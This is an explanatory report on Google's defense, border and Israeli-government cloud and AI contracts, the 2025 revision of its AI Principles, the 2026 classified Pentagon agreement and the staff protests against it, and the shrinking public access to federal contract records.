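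Later reporting, which did not rely on Tech Inquiry, cast doubt on that defense. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*, from December 2024, drew on a 63-page overview that Israel published on its contracting website. The overview said that Israel had adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, that the adjusted terms were "the only terms that shall apply", and that the government could "make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalog. A Google lawyer had warned executives in 2020, before the company bid, that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government".

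The adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far they differ from Google's usual ones. A Google spokesperson said the company had been "very clear" about the contract and the terms governing it, but declined to discuss the passage on adjusted terms. That October, Kent Walker had told employees that Nimbus was not designed for classified or sensitive military work, and that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to its usual policies.

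Google was less confident before it signed. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*, published in May 2025, quotes an internal report from January 2021, parts of which The New York Times had already reported. According to the report, Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software and could not restrict what information the Ministry of Defense or the security service moved to the cloud. The report warned that Israel could use Google's services for "the facilitation of human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank". It also estimated possible revenue of $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to Israeli companies. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, advised the company to withhold AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli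 military.

The internal files partly support Google's public position. They describe the Ministry of Defense's work under Nimbus as unclassified and assign classified work to a separate contract, although unclassified work can still be military. The files also describe a much closer relationship than an ordinary cloud sale. A team of Israeli employees with security clearances would receive information they could not share with the rest of Google and would take part in joint drills with government agencies. Google had no such arrangement with any other country at the time.

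According to a second internal report, Google must consult Israel before answering requests from foreign investigators and in some cases get its approval, even if the delay or refusal breaches another country's legal orders. Poulson had raised a similar concern in 2022, citing a former Google security executive's public argument that Nimbus was partly meant to keep data about the Israeli military away from the International Criminal Court. Davies and Abraham (October 2025) likewise reported in *Google & Amazon agreed to 'stringent & unorthodox controls'* that the contract had terms for sidestepping legal orders.

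Google declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about the files and repeated its statement of the year before. "Nothing has changed," it read.

### Did the AI Principles cover cloud customers?

On the reading most favorable to Google, neither case breaks its 2018 pledge not to "design or deploy" certain AI applications, because customers of a general cloud service design the applications and decide where to use them. The principal purpose of an image classifier is not to injure or spy on anyone, and the principles openly allowed work with governments and armed forces. One employee, speaking anonymously and not for the company, told The Intercept in 2022 that Google interpreted the principles so narrowly that they did not apply to buyers of its cloud. When the news site Defense One asked how the principles fitted with Google's Pentagon work, a spokesperson gave a similarly relaxed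 answer, saying "our technology can be used fairly broadly by the military."

Google's conduct in 2018 counts against completely exempting general-purpose tools from its AI Principles. Google gave the principles as one reason for not bidding on JEDI, a general cloud contract. The principles also treated whether a tool was general-purpose or custom as a factor in judging its likely uses, which would be pointless if general-purpose tools were exempt. The word "deploy" is ambiguous too. If a customer's model runs on Google's servers, Google is arguably helping to deploy it.

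The critics focused more on what the service makes possible. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google AI researcher who helped organize the Maven protests, told The Intercept in 2020 that small companies like Anduril license computing power they could not build themselves. "This cannot be viewed as a neutral business relationship," she said. Poulson accused Google of a strategy to "enjoy the high profit margin of cloud services while avoiding any accountability" for their effects. He also said the contract showed that Google was comfortable with CBP and Anduril surveilling migrants through its AI. That claim goes further than the statement of work. Whittaker's claim that Anduril could not operate as it did without such infrastructure is plausible for cloud computing in general, but the contract does not show that Anduril depended on Google.

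The critics have a stronger case about enforcement. A rule about how customers use Google's cloud is hard to enforce if Google cannot see what they do with it, and a Google employee told The Intercept in 2022 that "we have no technical capacity to monitor what our customers are doing". The internal Nimbus report, written before Google signed, supports this for at least one customer. When an employee asked Walker in 2024 how Google kept Nimbus consistent with the AI Principles, he cited the terms of service and the acceptable use policy. So for cloud customers, the pledge seems to have depended on the same terms that Israel had adjusted.

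The CBP case mainly concerns the clause on surveillance. A tower that picks out people approaching a border is a surveillance tool, but the clause covered only surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and many governments watch their borders with cameras. The 2019 petitioners instead argued that CBP and its sister agency ICE were in "grave violation of international human rights law". That claim concerns the customer's record, whereas Google's clause on human rights concerned the technology's purpose, and an abusive agency can still buy translation software for an innocent purpose.

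The 2020 contract names Google's AI but does not show that CBP used it on images from the towers. The 2025 plan does involve those images, but IBM and Equitus supply the AI that analyzes them, and Google supplies the servers. Google had also dropped its list of excluded applications two months before The Intercept's report. A verdict would require knowing whether INVNT ever ran Anduril's images through Google's AI, what CBP told Google in 2020, and whether MAGE was handling video from the towers before February 2025.

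Nimbus is relevant to all four clauses. Its customers include Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned weapons maker, and one Google employee pointed out that object recognition is useful for targeting. That makes the weapons clause relevant, but a general image tool would probably pass the "principal purpose" test unless Google had adapted it for targeting. Whether Nimbus violates the clauses on surveillance and human rights depends on how Israeli agencies used the tools, which neither the training materials nor the contract terms show.

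The clause on overall harm was the hardest for Google to satisfy, because it applied to risks as well as to proven abuse. The 2021 report identified a material risk, so the clause required Google to weigh that risk against the benefits and to add safety constraints. Withholding AI tools from the military would have been one such constraint, but the portal Poulson found suggests that Google offered them. The report also recommended getting further assurances from Israel, but it is unclear whether Google did so.

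Google may still have kept to this clause if it weighed the benefits properly and found other safeguards. Outsiders would need the adjusted terms of service and Google's review of Nimbus under its AI Principles to judge whether it did. They would also need Israel's usage records to know what it did with the tools, and Google itself may not have a complete view of those records.

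## Google's return to military work and the loss of public contract records, 2021 to 2026

The disputes over CBP and Nimbus were about how to interpret Google's list of excluded applications. Google dropped the list in February 2025. By then it had been back in the Pentagon's main cloud program for two years, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its AI for classified work. Meanwhile, the federal databases that Tech Inquiry relies on became harder to use and lost some records. Nearly everything known about Google's latest Pentagon deals comes from news outlets and official notices rather than from Tech Inquiry.

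### The Pentagon's shared cloud

After the Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021, it planned to divide the replacement, JWCC, among several companies. Google had said in 2018 that it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the contract had been split, and it now competed for a share of JWCC. Fortune (2021) doubted that a protest like the one in 2018 would stop it. The 4,000 employees who signed the earlier petition were roughly 4 percent of the workforce, while about 5 percent of Google's employees were veterans or active members of the military. Google's role was still undecided, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the work would violate the AI Principles.

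The Pentagon awarded Google a Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract in December 2022. According to the notice in AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*, JWCC provides cloud services at all classification levels, "from the strategic level to the tactical edge", where "tactical edge" means computing close to the fighting. The Pentagon committed no money at signing. Its agencies place separate orders directly with the cloud companies, so Google is named on the contract, as it was not with Maven.

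The Navy announced orders for Google's and Oracle's clouds in December 2025. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) describes the purchase as cloud computing services, a name that does not reveal much by itself.

### The revision of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google published new AI Principles under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. The new text has no list of applications that Google will not pursue.

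| Excluded in 2018 | Closest wording in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google develops and deploys AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | None |
| Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | None on surveillance, only a general commitment to promote privacy and security |
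| Technologies with a purpose that goes against international law and human rights | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

The clause on overall harm changed least, because Google weighed the benefits against the risks under both versions. Google removed the weapons clause and replaced its promise to refuse certain work on human rights grounds with a promise to follow certain procedures.

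Hassabis and Manyika cited competition between countries over AI as a political reason. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They also gave a technical reason, arguing that AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology and that governments and other organizations had since published frameworks for it.

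The political reason is a better argument for working with the Pentagon than for deleting the list. The 2018 principles already allowed a lot of military work, and democracies can lead in AI without Google dropping its promise on surveillance. The technical reason is stronger, because the old weapons clause depended on a technology's "principal purpose" and a model that can do almost anything has no principal purpose.

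Human Rights Watch objected within days. Anna Bacciarelli, its senior AI researcher, said Google, an industry leader, was abandoning red lines it had set for itself, and that this showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. The group also warned that AI makes it harder to establish who is responsible for battlefield decisions. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, predicted the company would now probably deploy technology that can kill people.

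Bacciarelli's argument about voluntary rules is hard to dispute here, because Google could change them without anyone's consent. Mitchell's prediction went further than the new text, in which Google permits weapons work but does not announce any.

### The 2025 contract

Five months later the Pentagon gave Google an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes using "frontier AI", the most advanced models available. The prototypes were for both "warfighting and enterprise domains", according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). (The Defense Department began using the name Department of War later that year.) The Pentagon initially committed only $1,999,998. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed similar agreements.

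Google announced the contract itself. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Jim Kelly (2025) wrote that the Pentagon "may deploy" Google's AI and cloud infrastructure, and that a version of Google's cloud that runs disconnected from outside networks was now cleared for top secret data. Google had given missing clearances as one of its two reasons for staying out of JEDI.

Neither announcement explained what Google would do. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gave some details from more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents on the four companies' deals, which The Intercept obtained through a FOIA lawsuit. The prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Google also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on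 "responsible AI". In return, the Pentagon could brief Google on military operations and threats to help it develop its technology.

Building prototypes with military advice is a closer relationship than selling standard cloud services to CBP or the Israeli government, and is more like custom work, as Maven was. The contract language also mentions refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". "Autonomous systems" could mean armed or unarmed drones, and the released pages don't establish which, if any, Google worked on. Later versions of the contracts added products whose descriptions the government redacted.

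The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the Pentagon should rely on independent assessments.

In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, for GenAI.mil, a new service for its roughly three million civilian and military employees. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would help the military quickly analyze video and imagery, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). Maven had begun with the same task. Google was the portal's first supplier. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined in August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

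### The drone swarm contest

Google did turn down one military project after dropping its list. In early 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on February 11, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Records Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

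Google publicly gave a different reason. A spokesperson said that "we decided not to pursue a bid" so that the company could focus on work where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review, according to *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's repost of the story. The spokesperson's wording is odd, because Google had already submitted a successful proposal. Still, the order of events does not prove that the ethics review caused the withdrawal. If it did, Google still has limits on weapons work, but they are no longer public.

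### The classified agreement

By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful" use of their models on classified networks. Anthropic would agree only if the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has challenged that label in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms. In April 2026 Erin Woo of The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google was negotiating on similar terms but had proposed extra language to restrict some uses.

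Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27. Google said the deal amended its existing contract and gave the Pentagon API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models. The deal allows the Pentagon to use the models for "any lawful governmental purpose".

Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the agreement's wording on the two disputed uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (including target selection). Under the agreement, Google's AI is "not intended" for either and "should not be used" for them without "appropriate human oversight and control". But the agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

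Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that the restriction does not bind the Pentagon because "should not," unlike "shall not," creates no enforceable obligation. The sentence on vetoes supports that reading, since it would be strange to give Google an enforceable limit on how the military uses its models while denying it any right to control lawful decisions.

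The law may not be much of a limit either. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports legal experts' view that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which would amount to mass surveillance. The wording also covers only domestic surveillance, whereas the 2018 clause applied to surveillance anywhere. It accepts autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight but doesn't define "appropriate". Read literally, the phrase about oversight could also permit domestic mass surveillance if a person supervises it.

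Google also agreed to adjust its models' safety settings at the government's request, according to The Information, cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own settings. Bullock took Google's term to mean that the company must remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that only part of OpenAI's contract was public and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

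A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried about the precedent for future systems. In the nearer term, the models will probably be used for analysis that informs people's decisions, which was also Maven's purpose.

### The staff letter and Walker's defense

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject the deal. The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the employees: "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power." The number of signatures later reached about a thousand, a quarter of the number in 2018.

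Many staff did not know there was anything to sign. Transformer reported that they learned of the deal from the news, and that the closest thing to an announcement was a note by Kent Walker in a routine newsletter. The note supported the "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention an agreement. Laura Nolan, the Tech Inquiry co-founder who had left Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. Word of Maven had spread on an internal mailing list. Nolan also thought that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power.

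Walker defended military work in a memo the next day. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He said staying engaged would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, and that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". He noted that Google's earlier classified work included cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare, and that governments could already use open-source AI for national security.

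Walker's examples do not address the employees' objection. The employees were worried about surveillance and weapons, and Google had already said in 2018 that its pledge allowed work on cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare. His point about open-source AI is better, since the Pentagon would still have AI if Google refused. But the Pentagon evidently thought Gemini offered something more, or it would not have needed the agreement. Walker also acknowledged that the tools were "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but his statement is no more binding than the contract.

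The protest did not stop the deal. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that the employees turned to demanding more transparency and better oversight, and that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. That left more work for the companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, though it is not clear how much went to Google.

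That month, the government had still not given The Intercept the papers on the use of Google's products in classified networks, and Google did not comment. OpenAI's classified amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The released Google documents have no similar section, but this is weak evidence about Google's safeguards because its equivalent amendment was among the unreleased papers.

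### The deleted Maven records

In October 2024, Poulson reported in his newsletter, All-Source Intelligence, that the government had removed older records of two contracts from the federal databases. The larger was Pavement, the $142 million Maven contract from his map of subcontractors. The other, worth $52.25 million, was for combining open-source and commercially available data on an Army network.

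Both contracts were with ECS Federal, and neither is evidence of work by Google. ECS had been the prime contractor for Google's work on Maven, but Pavement's identification number dates it to fiscal year 2020, after Google's Maven contract expired. Poulson named Microsoft and Amazon, but not Google, in connection with Pavement.

Ten days after Poulson asked for comment, a defense official cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases. One lists eleven kinds of contract action that agencies can keep out of FPDS, including those that would reveal classified information or compromise national security. The other exempts agencies that are not subject to the FAR, such as the CIA. The official would not tell Poulson which exempt agency was involved or whether the national security grounds applied.

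The Pentagon defended the deletion without fully explaining it. The rules allow secrecy, but these records had been public for at least three years, and Tech Inquiry had kept copies that anyone can still look up by contract number. The copies also let outsiders show that the records existed. If the government deleted a record naming Google before anyone had saved it, the deletion might leave no trace.

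### Why Other Transaction agreements are harder to trace

Google's 2025 contract is an Other Transaction agreement, which falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). NASA first used such agreements during the space race to buy from small suppliers. A 2016 defense law made it easier for the Pentagon to use them for full production as well as prototypes. One such agreement, for Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles, had a ceiling of about $22 billion.

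USASpending.gov leaves out Other Transaction agreements. Congress has not required agencies to report them there, and the Government Accountability Office warned in 2023 that the public would lack complete information until it did. Poulson had mapped Maven's subcontractors using USASpending data, so the same method would not work for these agreements. FPDS was therefore the main public source on them.

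*The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars* (Poulson, 2025) reported on January 27, 2025, that FPDS no longer showed these agreements to anonymous visitors. To see them, visitors had to log in with a government account, provide their name and address, and accept that security staff might monitor their browsing. Two help desk workers told Poulson the change was intentional. The next morning he found that anonymous access was back and added an update. The government did not explain either change.

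A more lasting change came in February 2026, when the government closed the FPDS website and sent users to SAM.gov instead. 404 Media's *The Government Just Made it Harder to See* described the replacement as "demonstrably harder" to use for finding out what agencies buy. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called FPDS "the first tool that many investigative journalists and researchers would reach for", in a passage beSpacific quoted under the same title.

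In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson corrected reports that FPDS had shut down completely. Its API, which programs use to download records, still worked, so groups with their own software, like Tech Inquiry, could keep collecting them. But SAM.gov, the new site, again required an account to view Other Transaction agreements and strictly limited automated downloads. Poulson also reported that a security researcher had planted two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI in official databases to demonstrate a flaw. The fakes did not involve Google, but they are a reason to check surprising subcontract data against another source.

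Both the Pentagon and Google announced Google's agreement. Its entry in the commercial database HigherGov, *HQ08832590013*, has the description "FRONTIER AI GOOGLE PROTOTYPE", so a search for Google's name would find it. But the entry, last modified in August 2025, lists a potential value of $2.0 million, one percent of the announced ceiling, and an end date of July 2027, a year later than the date in the Pentagon's notice. Poulson raised the same problem with the value of OpenAI's agreement, which had paid out about $2 million "despite widespread claims of its $200 million value".

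Poulson does not seem to have published an investigation of Google's 2025 agreement or its classified amendment, and Google has been a minor subject in his newsletter since 2025. In June 2025 he covered protests and the treatment of journalists at a military AI expo in Washington. One headline called the expo "Google-affiliated," although the connection given was Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Google comes up in the article on OpenAI and Cyber Command only because the wiretapping company PenLink trains its customers to obtain suspects' Google search histories.
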